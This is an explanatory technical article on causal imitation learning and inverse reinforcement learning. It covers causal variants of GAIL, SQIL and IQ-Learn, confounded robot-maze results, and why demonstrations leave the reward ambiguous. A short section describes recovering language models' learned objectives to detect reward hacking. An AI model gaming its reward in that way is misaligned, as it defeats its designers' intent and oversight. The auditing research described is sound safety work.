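Causal GAIL allows any function of the recorded observations and actions as a reward, with a penalty on extreme ones. It trains the policy against a *discriminator* D, a classifier that gives each combination of observations and actions a number between 0 and 1:

1. Derive the formula for the occupancy measure, as in Causal MWAL.
2. Draw combinations from the demonstrations and from the current policy's occupancy measure.
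3. Adjust the discriminator so that its output moves towards 1 for the expert's combinations and towards 0 for the policy's.
4. Adjust the policy so that it produces more of the combinations with a high output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

The surrogate reward in step 4 is −log(1 − D). Suppose the driver accelerates 90% of the time and the policy 60%. The best discriminator then gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 for accelerating and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 for not accelerating. The surrogate rewards are about 0.92 and 0.22, so the policy starts to accelerate more often. Once it accelerates 90% of the time, the discriminator gives 0.5 for both actions, so their rewards are equal and no longer change the policy.

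If the policy switched entirely to the action with the higher reward, it would always accelerate. Only the expert would then hold back, so the discriminator's output for holding back would rise to 1, and the reward for holding back would grow without limit. Practical versions therefore update both the policy and the discriminator in small steps, but training can still be unstable.

The surrogate reward depends on the policy as well as the expert and ends up flat, so an engineer cannot infer the expert's aims from it. Causal GAIL also only matches the expert, so in some experiments Ruan and colleagues added a reward-augmentation bonus to outperform the expert.

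### Tests with constructed rewards

Ruan and colleagues compared four methods in eight experiments, each repeated 100 times. Plain cloning and plain IRL use every observation available before each action. Causal cloning uses inputs that satisfy the backdoor criterion and switches to plain cloning when none exist. Causal IRL uses Causal MWAL when the reward is linear and Causal GAIL when it is not.

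The researchers wrote the reward function themselves in every experiment, including those with real footage and images. They needed one to score the policies, but the scores therefore don't measure how well a policy would serve an actual driver.

In the table, "hint" means that causal IRL was given the information that the average reward is monotone in certain variables. The last column gives the highest average reward that any policy with causal IRL's inputs could achieve, calculated from the printed models.

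| Experiment | Cloning | IRL | Causal cloning | Causal IRL | Expert | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action backdoor model, hint | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| HighD footage, hint | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| HighD footage, no hint | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| MNIST images | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Infinite-horizon driving | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.80 | unknown |
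| Front-door model, hint | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Backdoor model, linear reward | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Front-door model, linear reward | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The two HighD rows are the most informative because they differ only in the hint. The speeds and accelerations come from the footage, and Ruan and colleagues added a hidden coin that comes up heads 62% of the time. On heads, the reward is 1 if the car travels at least 0.4 units slower than the car in front, and on tails, it is 1 if the car does not. The real drivers did not know about the coin. They were that much slower in 38% of cases, so their average reward is about 0.47.

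The data also include a collider, W, which depends on both the coin and the driver's choice of speed. The methods that use W as an input score only 0.38. The causal analysis rules out W as an input, and dropping it brings causal IRL to 0.49, the same score as the expert. Adding the hint raises the score to 0.62.

Under the printed reward, a policy that always stays slower than the car in front earns 0.62, and one that never does earns 0.38. Ruan and colleagues describe a bonus for higher speed, but this hint would push the score towards 0.38. Either the formula or the description must be wrong.

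The other two experiments with a hint have similar problems. In the two-action backdoor model, the hint is that the reward is monotone in both actions, and the bonus favours high values of each. But under the printed functions, the average reward is 0.8 when the two actions differ and 0.2 when they agree, so an agent that took the high value of both would earn 0.2. The score of 0.24 for plain cloning is also inconsistent with these functions, under which an exact clone would earn at least 0.32. In the front-door model, raising X increases the average reward when Z = 1 but lowers it when Z = 0. The simulations may have used functions other than the printed ones, but the published description is not enough to reproduce these scores.

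The linear backdoor model has no such discrepancy. Its reward is half the first action plus half a later observation, which the second action can set to 1. The best policy always sets both actions to their high values and earns a reward of 1. Causal MWAL earns 0.98 because it uses the fact that neither weight is negative.

In the MNIST experiment, the action affects whether an image of a handwritten digit shows a 0 or a 1. The agent gets a reward of 0.75 for a 1, plus 0.25 when a hidden cause is present. Choosing X = 0 produces a 1 in 80% of cases, and choosing X = 1 does so in 20%, so always choosing X = 0 would earn 0.79 on average. Causal IRL earns 0.75, close to that value, even though the variable between action and reward is an image.

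Plain IRL scores 0.37 on the images, where the worst available policy would score 0.34, and 0.50 in the linear front-door model, where the worst would also score 0.50. Confounding cannot explain such poor results, because the expert's action is independent of the hidden cause in both models, so ordinary prediction is correct. An IRL algorithm given the same information about the reward should have found the same policy as the causal version. These two rows therefore show that Causal MWAL works with a front-door formula, but not that it needed one.

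The infinite-horizon experiment simulates one car following another. At each step, the agent sees both speeds and the gap between the cars, and chooses how much to accelerate or brake. Road conditions and the expert's skill are hidden. The reward combines efficiency, comfort and safety, and a collision brings a penalty and ends the run. Cloning and IRL use only the current state, while the causal methods also use the previous state and action.

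The averages in that experiment are much less certain than those in the other experiments. Ruan and colleagues report 0.435 ± 7.160 for cloning, 0.457 ± 3.718 for IRL, 0.669 ± 1.789 for causal cloning and 0.868 ± 0.327 for causal IRL. The first three methods are too close to rank, even if the ± figures are standard deviations and averaging over 100 repetitions makes the uncertainty ten times smaller. The clearest difference is in the spread, which is smallest for causal IRL.

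### Why longer tasks defeat these methods

In July 2026, Tagor and colleagues tested the causal methods on tasks with many-jointed robots or goals hundreds of steps away, which none of the experiments above include. Causal GAIL's performance fell even faster than causal cloning's. It reached 84.6% of the expert's success rate with an ant-shaped robot in a medium maze, 13.1% in a large one, and zero with a humanoid robot.

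Causal GAIL fails because it learns only from runs of the current policy, so the discriminator can compare the agent with the expert only in places the agent has reached. A robot that has never reached the last third of a maze gets no useful signal about how to behave there until it reaches it by exploring. In the large maze, the trained robot moved sensibly for about two thirds of the way.

Choosing the inputs with the exact sequential criterion is also slow. It took 4.1 hours for an episode of 2,000 steps, compared with a few seconds for the short sliding window that Tagor and colleagues use instead. They gave the ant a window of 10 steps and the humanoid a window of 2. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best. Most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps, which makes the input very large.

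The window is safe only if hidden influences do not reach too far back. The version that Tagor and colleagues released in March 2026 required only that no arrow in the diagram span more than k steps. The July version has a counterexample in which every arrow spans one step. Hidden causes link each action to the next, each observation to the next, and the last observation to the reward. Using recent actions and observations as inputs opens a path through these links to an action just outside the window, and from there to the reward. Widening the window blocks that path but opens a similar one further back, so no fixed window is enough in this example. The July theorem therefore also limits how far such chains of hidden causes can reach.

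### Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn

Tagor and colleagues took two existing algorithms that handle long tasks and changed only their inputs, removing variables that the causal diagram rules out. Both algorithms learn a *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. Both are *off-policy*, meaning they can learn from steps taken by the expert or by earlier versions of the agent, as well as from the agent's latest runs.

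Causal SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) doesn't infer a reward. It works as follows:

1. Use the windowed criterion to choose the inputs, and re-encode the demonstrations with those inputs.
2. Label each step of the expert with a reward of 1.
3. Let the agent act, and label each of its steps with a reward of 0.
4. Train the Q-function on equal numbers of both, so that the value of an action is its label plus 0.99 times the value of the situation it leads to.
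5. Adjust the policy towards actions with high values, with a bonus for staying somewhat random, and return to step 3.

The benefit on long tasks comes from step 4. If every step on the expert's route gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, following the route indefinitely has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A place from which the robot can rejoin the route in ten steps has a value of about 90, even if those ten steps give no reward. The robot can therefore learn to return to the route after drifting away, which a clone never learns because the demonstrations don't show it.

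Causal IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) does infer a reward, but without a separate discriminator. It learns a Q-function and calculates the reward that the function implies:

r(z, x) = Q(z, x) − γV(z′)

Here z′ is the next situation, V(z′) is its value under the current policy, and γ is 0.99. If an action has a Q-value of 50 and leads to a situation with a value of 40, the implied reward is 50 − 0.99 × 40 = 10.4. Training raises the implied reward on the expert's steps, with a penalty of half its average square over all steps to stop it from growing without limit. The policy then moves towards actions with high Q-values, as in Causal SQIL.

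This is a version of the penalized game. In a task with one decision and a fixed policy, take a combination that makes up a share e of the expert's steps and a share p of the agent's. The best implied reward for it is 2e / (e + p), exactly twice the output of GAIL's best discriminator. With the earlier driver, accelerating gets 1.2 and holding back gets 0.4. (This follows the pseudocode. The main text of the paper prints a different objective, which would push the implied reward on the expert's steps to zero.)

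### Results in the confounded mazes

Tagor and colleagues modified mazes from OGBench, an existing set of simulated robot tasks. The ant with the wind-disturbed compass has 8 joints, 35 recorded observations and up to 1,000 steps to reach the goal. The humanoid has 21 joints, 89 observations and up to 2,000 steps. Hidden tremors push the humanoid and disturb a vibration sensor, and the imitator cannot see the velocity of the humanoid's centre of mass. The causal methods ignore the compass and the vibration sensor.

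The experts were programs that Tagor and colleagues made by cloning existing demonstrations and then improving the clones by reinforcement learning in the disturbed mazes. Even the experts could not observe the wind or the tremors, so they often failed. After training, the researchers tested all methods under a different distribution of wind or tremors. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

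| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best non-causal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The new algorithms clearly beat causal cloning in the first three mazes. The results from the fourth are weak evidence, because the expert almost always failed and the researchers could do only 100 test runs per imitation method instead of 1,000. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn each beat the expert once, by about three percentage points. Each method had only three training runs, so these leads may not be repeatable.

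Tagor and colleagues summarise the results by adding up success rates across the four mazes and dividing by the expert's total. This gives 91.4% for Causal SQIL, 89.7% for Causal IQ-Learn and 73.8% for causal cloning, but it gives most weight to the easy mazes. Averaging the percentages for each maze instead gives 93% for Causal SQIL, 75% for Causal IQ-Learn and 76% for causal cloning. Without the unreliable fourth maze, the averages are 86% for both Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn and 64% for causal cloning. Causal SQIL beats cloning in all three calculations, but whether Causal IQ-Learn does depends on how the fourth maze, the hardest, is counted.

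Causal IQ-Learn was also sensitive to the time limit. In the large ant maze, its success rate fell from 58.9% to 32.4% when the limit rose from 1,000 to 1,500 steps, although extra time should make the goal easier to reach. Causal cloning's success rate fell from 39.8% to 25.3%, while Causal SQIL's stayed at about 46%.

Every algorithm except cloning also trained in the simulator, with SQIL and IQ-Learn training for two million steps. Some of the gain over cloning may come from this extra experience.

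### When ignoring the compass pays off

During training, the methods that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it. The compass-based methods failed badly only when the wind changed. Testing under the training conditions would not have revealed the problem, and might even have led an engineer to use the compass, since it gives real information about the robot's direction as long as the wind doesn't change.

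The cost of using the compass depends on how badly the wind disturbs it. Tagor and colleagues varied this in the medium ant maze:

| Disturbance of the compass | SQIL | Causal SQIL | GAIL | Causal GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80.2 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 87.8 | 40.0 | 83.4 |
| 85% | 0.0 | 82.6 | 38.4 | 79.5 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 |

With a 15% disturbance, plain GAIL does slightly better than Causal GAIL because the compass is still mostly right. With a 50% disturbance, plain SQIL never reaches the goal. In the large maze, even a 15% disturbance is harmful, and the best non-causal method succeeds in 21.2% of runs, compared with 51.8% for Causal SQIL.

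Many other methods for making imitators robust change how much weight each recorded situation gets in training. Tagor and colleagues prove that, in a small example, such reweighting cannot remove confounding. A robot chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which succeeds 75% of the time. The wind blows on a quarter of days during the demonstrations, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time.

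The imitator cannot see which way it faces, but it has a compass that reads backwards when the wind blows. The compass still predicts the expert's choice better than chance in every recorded situation, so the most accurate deterministic clone follows it, no matter how the engineer weights those situations. This clone succeeds 69% of the time in the training weather, close to the expert's 75%. When the wind blows on three quarters of days, the clone's success rate falls to 40%. In that windier weather, a clone that ignores the compass and reproduces the expert's frequencies succeeds 58% of the time, the same as the expert.

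### Limits of the scaled-up methods

Like the earlier methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn need a correct causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues warn that omitting a single arrow from a hidden cause to an action can lead to the wrong inputs. They contrast their approach with 2025 methods from Shao and colleagues and from Zeng and colleagues, which use *instrumental variables*, recorded quantities that influence the imitator's inputs but are unrelated to the hidden cause. Those methods don't need a known diagram, but they make stronger assumptions about the form of the disturbance or how long it lasts.

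Where hidden influences last too long for the sliding window, Tagor and colleagues suggest that a neural network could summarise a longer history. The diagram would still be needed to choose the network's inputs, because training a network to predict the expert's actions does not stop it from using a compass that improves those predictions.

Both algorithms also depend more on a good expert than cloning does, because they treat the expert's steps as a source of reward. Tagor and colleagues suggest this is probably why Causal IQ-Learn did poorly in the large humanoid maze, where the expert demonstrator succeeded 7% of the time.

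Neither algorithm takes knowledge about the true reward as input. Causal SQIL fixes its labels in advance, and Causal IQ-Learn can infer any reward that its Q-function implies. An engineer who knows that more distance is better than less therefore cannot use that knowledge to get the kind of improvement that the hint produced on the HighD footage. Tagor and colleagues leave combining Causal IQ-Learn with such knowledge to future work.

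## What demonstrations reveal about the true reward and what they leave open

Demonstrations do not determine the reward, even if the agent sees everything the expert sees and has unlimited data. The agent would then know exactly how often the expert takes each action in each state, and where each action leads. But because the demonstrations do not record rewards, no policy's expected reward is identifiable. The expert's choices still carry some information about the reward function.

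### Many rewards for one behaviour

The simplest reward that fits any expert's behavior is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the expert's policy most outperforms the alternatives. This heuristic excludes the zero reward, but the expert may have been optimizing a different reward from the one it selects.

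Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, as does adding the same constant to the reward at every step if the agent cannot affect how long the task lasts. Both changes are harmless because they amount to a change of units.

*Potential shaping* can change a reward beyond recognition. Write z for the current state, x for the action, z′ for the next state and γ for the discount factor, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and set

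r′(z, x, z′) = r(z, x, z′) + γΦ(z′) − Φ(z)

The agent gains reward for entering a state and loses reward for leaving it. Over a long run, each gain cancels against the loss one step later, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's total from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a worse policy look optimal.

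Take an environment with two states, A and B, where being in B pays 1 per step and being in A pays nothing. The actions "stay" and "switch" do what their names suggest, and the discount is 0.9. With a potential of 0 at A and 20 at B, the rewards become:

| State | Action | Next state | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | switch | B | 0 | 18 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | −1 |
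| B | switch | A | 1 | −19 |

The best policy under both the true reward and the shaped reward is to switch in A and stay in B. From A, this policy is worth 9 under either reward. From B, it is worth 10 under the true reward and −10 under the shaped reward. A single wrong action lowers the value by 0.9 in either state, under either reward. The shaped reward seems to describe someone who enjoys going to B but dislikes being there, yet this person would behave exactly like the real expert.

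### The shaped reward in a changed environment

If the effects of the two actions in A are swapped, "stay" leads to B and "switch" keeps the agent in A. An agent with the shaped reward then gets 18 for every "switch" in A, 180 in total, and so remains in A forever. Its true reward is 0, but it could have had 9 by choosing "stay" once and then remaining in B.

Changing the discount can do the same damage even if the actions stay the same. Under the shaped reward, the agent receives 18 once for moving to B, then −1 for each step it stays there, or −19 for leaving. A higher discount gives those later penalties more weight. Above 18/19, about 0.947, the agent prefers never to leave A. At 0.95, it earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 19. A larger potential brings the threshold closer to the original discount. With a potential of 1,000 at B instead of 20, a discount of 0.901 is enough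 to keep the agent in A.

Learning a reward that depends on where actions lead, which the table ignores, would not necessarily prevent the trouble caused by the swap. If the agent had kept the full formula, the swap would do no harm, because a step from A to A would earn 0 whichever action produced it. But in the original environment "switch" never leads from A to A, so the demonstrations contain no such step, and a learner can assign it a reward of 18, or a million, without contradicting them.

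### What an imperfect expert adds

A flawless expert reveals only which action is best in each state. An expert reveals more if they sometimes make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose more reward. A common model of such an expert adds λ times the entropy of the expert's choices to the reward, as a bonus for random behaviour. With λ = 1, this expert takes the better action 71% of the time in each of our two states. If the reward for being in B were 2, they would do so 86% of the time. An agent that knows λ can therefore infer the scale of the reward from these frequencies, but not the potential, because the shaped reward also produces 71%.

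Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits an expert of this kind. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(z, x) = λ log π(x | z) + v(z) − γ Σ P(z′ | z, x) v(z′)

makes the observed policy π optimal, and no other rewards do. The sum runs over next states, and v(z) turns out to be the value of being in state z, including the bonus for randomness. The expert's choices depend on immediate reward plus expected future value, so they don't show how the total divides between the two.

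Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The recordings supply k − 1 independent action frequencies per state, or n(k − 1) in total, which leaves n degrees of freedom. In the example, the agent has to infer four rewards from two frequencies.

Setting v to zero in the formula gives a reward of −0.34 for the expert's usual action and −1.24 for the other action. These rewards describe an expert who ignores the future and prefers the usual action for its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such an expert.

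Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask when this ambiguity matters. They group rewards that would produce the same data. The data are good enough for a given use if every reward in a group leads to the same result. For noisy experts, they prove that the rewards in a group differ by potential shaping and, when the reward can depend on the next state, by changes that keep each action's average reward in each state the same. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as 101 and −99, so the expert behaves the same way under both.

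Neither freedom does harm in the environment where the expert acted. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that all rewards that fit a noisy expert rank all policies there in the same order. Rewards that fit a flawless expert agree on the best policy but can disagree about the rest. This disagreement matters when the imitator sees less than the expert did, because the imitator may be unable to follow the best policy and have to choose among the others.

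Other kinds of data can settle what demonstrations leave open. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare two short pieces of behaviour and make more mistakes when the two are close in value. With unlimited comparisons and a known noise level, these determine the reward of every step that can occur. In the example, one would ask people whether a step spent in B is better than a step spent in A. Comparisons without mistakes reveal less, because they show which piece is better but not by how much.

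### Watching the expert in a second environment

A handful of recordings of the noisy expert in the swapped environment, where the shaped reward fails, would be enough to reject that reward. The expert would choose "stay" in A 71% of the time there, while an agent with the shaped reward would almost always choose "switch".

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two environments, or two experts with the same reward but different discounts, determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough that no pair of non-constant value functions could explain the same reward in both. Our two environments meet this condition, and so does the original environment with two different discounts. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations still have a unique solution, but small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the reward.

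A deadline can serve the same purpose as the second environment. The expert's choice at the last step depends only on immediate rewards, because there is no future to consider. One step earlier, the choice also depends on what each state will be worth at the end. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such choices determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward function doesn't change over time and the agent knows what the final state is worth.

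Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that with a single environment and no deadline, a reward that fits the demonstrations can have any average value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes with rewards of 101 and −99, its average reward is 1. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 51%, the average rises to 3, and larger rewards can make the increase as large as we like. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the change in transition probabilities, rewards that fit the demonstrations can be the full distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

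These are worst cases, and a learner might choose a better reward than the worst one that fits the demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations by a noisy expert, drawn from one or more of ten training environments, and then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's largest shortfall across the new environments, multiplied by 100. In the even set, the training environments all differ from one another by about the same amount, while in the uneven set some are much more alike than others.

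| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the agent | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Here a reward inferred from demonstrations in one environment did worse than a copied policy in both sets, even though the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it should carry over better to new situations. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over several environments cut the shortfall by more than 80% in the even set.

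Villin and colleagues also prove that the shortfall in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no training environment reveals, so more demonstrations from the training environments cannot reduce it.

The algorithm chooses the environment that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which reveals that all the non-goal squares are worth the same. The guarantees assume that the agent knows how noisy the expert is, and all the tests use small environments.

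Sometimes a second set of demonstrations is impossible to collect. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider drivers recorded on a closed test track and a policy meant for city streets. They resolve the ambiguity in the reward with a normalization that fixes a reference policy's average reward in every state. They find that estimating the reward and then planning with it carries errors in the estimate into the plan. Solving both problems together removes the main effect of those errors, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

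The normalization has to hold for the true reward, however. Suppose the engineer fixes the reward of "stay" at 0 in both states of our example. The only reward that fits then assigns 9 to "switch" in A and −9 to "switch" in B. In the swapped environment, this reward also keeps the agent in A forever. If the engineer had known that the reward for staying is 0 in A and 1 in B, the method would have recovered the true reward. Hao and colleagues bound the error in estimating the normalized reward, taking the normalization as given.

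### Preferences and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how the expert turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. One planner might maximize the reward perfectly, while another might act as a forgetful or impulsive person would. The demonstrations show only the resulting policy.

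Any reward then fits any behaviour. An expert who moves to B and stays there may want to be in B and plan well, may want to be in A and reliably choose the worst available action, or may want nothing and act from habit. Observing more environments can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping but not this one, because an expert who always does the opposite of what they want would also end up in B after the swap. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards that, whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward that fits the demonstrations is at least half the largest possible loss.

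Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Their argument that this fails has three steps:

1. Every explanation contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself.
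2. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than the policy. One is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. Another is a short-sighted planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
3. A realistic explanation is longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to say by how much, and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

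The first two steps are theorems, given a reasonable programming language, but the third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree across cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements, about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple rule for separating preferences from errors.

A further theorem, which does not depend on the conjecture, shows that reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and changes the length of the program by at most a small constant. Even a small constant can matter, since each extra bit usually halves an explanation's prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. But the theorem does not show that the shorter version is the one with the person's real preferences.

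Later work has mostly tried to supply the missing assumptions. Skalse and Abate review several attempts. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and had serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) simulated many biases known from psychology. They found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. These results show that good assumptions help, but they do not refute the theorem.

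Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for the problem. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. In an engineering task, a modest one may be enough; for example, a company that hires trained drivers can safely assume they are not trying to crash.

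### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

Most IRL algorithms assume one of three planners. The expert may be flawless. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert chooses better actions more often, judging each by what it would earn if every later choice were perfect. A *maximum causal entropy* expert is the one described earlier, who gets a bonus for randomness. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in these models an algorithm can tolerate, even with unlimited data:

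| Assumed expert | Tolerated if only the best policy must be right | Tolerated if the ranking of all policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | nothing | nothing |
| Boltzmann-rational | any expert who tries every action and takes the best one most often | a wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong noise level |

As the middle row shows, a real driver does not have to follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as the driver's most frequent action in each state is the best one. But systematic mistakes violate this condition. If most drivers follow too closely in the rain, the algorithm will infer that following closely in the rain is good.

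With every model in the table, even a small error in the discount can make the inferred reward badly wrong. An expert behaves the same way under two rewards that differ by potential shaping at the expert's real discount, so the algorithm infers the same reward for both. Under another discount, the two rewards can be as far apart as possible, and then the inferred reward must be badly wrong for at least one of them. The same problem arises if the algorithm uses slightly wrong transition probabilities. Engineers often set the discount for convenience, and people don't seem to have a constant one. Psychologists find that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

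Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred reward. This result is less worrying because the proof relies on experts who are nearly indifferent between actions. For example, our noisy expert switches in A 50.02% of the time if the reward for being in B is 0.001, and 49.98% of the time if it is −0.001. Requiring the reward to have a minimum magnitude excludes such cases, as the lower limit of 0.5 on α did in the distance example.

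The analysis covers only experts who see the full state. A driver who reacts to a tail light that is missing from the model differs from all three planners in another way.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied IRL to large language models, treating the model as the expert. Companies often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward, and researchers want to know what objective the model actually learned. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs that objective as a separate reward network and searches it for features linked to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

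The formula of Cao and colleagues suggests what such a reconstruction can recover. If we treat a whole answer as one action, there is no future state, and the formula reduces to

r(prompt, answer) = λ log π(answer | prompt) + v(prompt)

with a free number v for every prompt. (If training also penalizes departures from an earlier version of the model, the ratio of the two versions' probabilities replaces π.) The outputs can then show which of two answers to the same prompt the model's objective favours, and by how much. They cannot show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. A separate network may be easier to inspect than the probabilities, but how it scores unfamiliar prompts depends on its design as well as on the data.

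An imitator can use any recovered reward that leads to good behaviour, but an auditor needs the one that explains what the model will do next. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore criticizes methods that return a single reward. It produces a probability distribution over rewards and narrows it over successive rounds of evidence. It also flags inferred objectives that seem fragile or rely on shortcuts. *Learning from Failures* (2025) argues that methods that treat all preference pairs equally inherit the classical ambiguity. It uses failures as additional constraints and proves that this narrows the set of rewards.

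Both approaches assume how the model's outputs relate to its objective, then reduce the ambiguity that remains. They cannot test that assumption with the same outputs. A reversed objective paired with a reversed planner predicts every output as well as the original pair does, so it keeps its share of the probability after any number of rounds unless the auditor excludes it at the start.

Language can also help when the expert is a person. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses demonstrations and accompanying instructions to identify which parts of the state are irrelevant, and training penalizes any reward that depends on them. This removes many candidate rewards that happen to fit a small number of demonstrations, but the result then depends on how well the language model identifies the irrelevant parts.

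### What the worst-case game needs

The game between policy and candidate reward avoids most of these problems as long as the agent stays in the environment of the demonstrations. If the expert and the policy start from the same states, potential shaping changes their average rewards by the same amount. The gap between them stays the same, so adding shaped versions of the candidates to the hypothesis class does not change the value of the game. Rescaling a candidate changes the size of the gap but not its sign. A policy that does at least as well as the expert under one reward therefore also does at least as well under every shaped or rescaled version of it, and the agent does not need to know which version is the true reward.

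The game also doesn't require a planner. It uses the expert's average reward under each candidate reward, regardless of why the expert acted that way. Assumptions about the expert's preferences and mistakes enter only through the choice of hypothesis class. For example, Syed and Schapire code every feature so that more of it is better, which excludes a driver who wants to crash. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Here the engineer makes it explicitly, whereas in an IRL algorithm with a built-in planner it would be implicit in the model of the expert.

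None of this helps an agent that uses the surrogate reward in a new environment. There the agent has no demonstrations, so it cannot compare itself with the expert, and the differences between the candidate rewards matter. Knowledge about the form of the reward can help. If the engineer knows that the reward depends only on the state, they can rule out the shaped reward in our example, because it gives different values to "stay" and "switch" in A. The expert's behaviour then shows that B is better than A, which is all the agent needs to know after the swap.

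When the reward signal is hidden, the surrogate r(x, z) represents the average reward over the variables the camera didn't record, and that average can change from place to place. Suppose the reward is U ⊕ Z, with U hidden and independent of everything recorded. On roads where U is 1 in 75% of cases, the average reward is 0.75 when Z = 0 and 0.25 when Z = 1. On roads where U is 1 in only 25% of cases, these averages are reversed. A surrogate that was exactly right for the first set of roads would lead the agent to prefer the worse outcome on the second.

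## Working without a trusted causal diagram

The methods described so far require engineers to justify every arrow in a causal diagram, including the arrows into the unrecorded reward. Engineers who cannot do this can use other methods, but each replaces the diagram with another assumption. They can work out how much damage hidden causes could do and plan for the worst case. If hidden disturbances fade with time, engineers can use older observations to filter them out. If the problem is a misleading input rather than a missing one, they can run experiments to find which inputs to remove.

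### Bounds on what a policy could earn

*Partial identification* means calculating the range of values the data allow when they don't determine a single value. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply it to imitation in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They assume a Markov decision process with rewards between 0 and 1, where an influence that the expert sees but the agent does not may affect the expert's action, the reward and the next state. This influence is independent from one step to the next.

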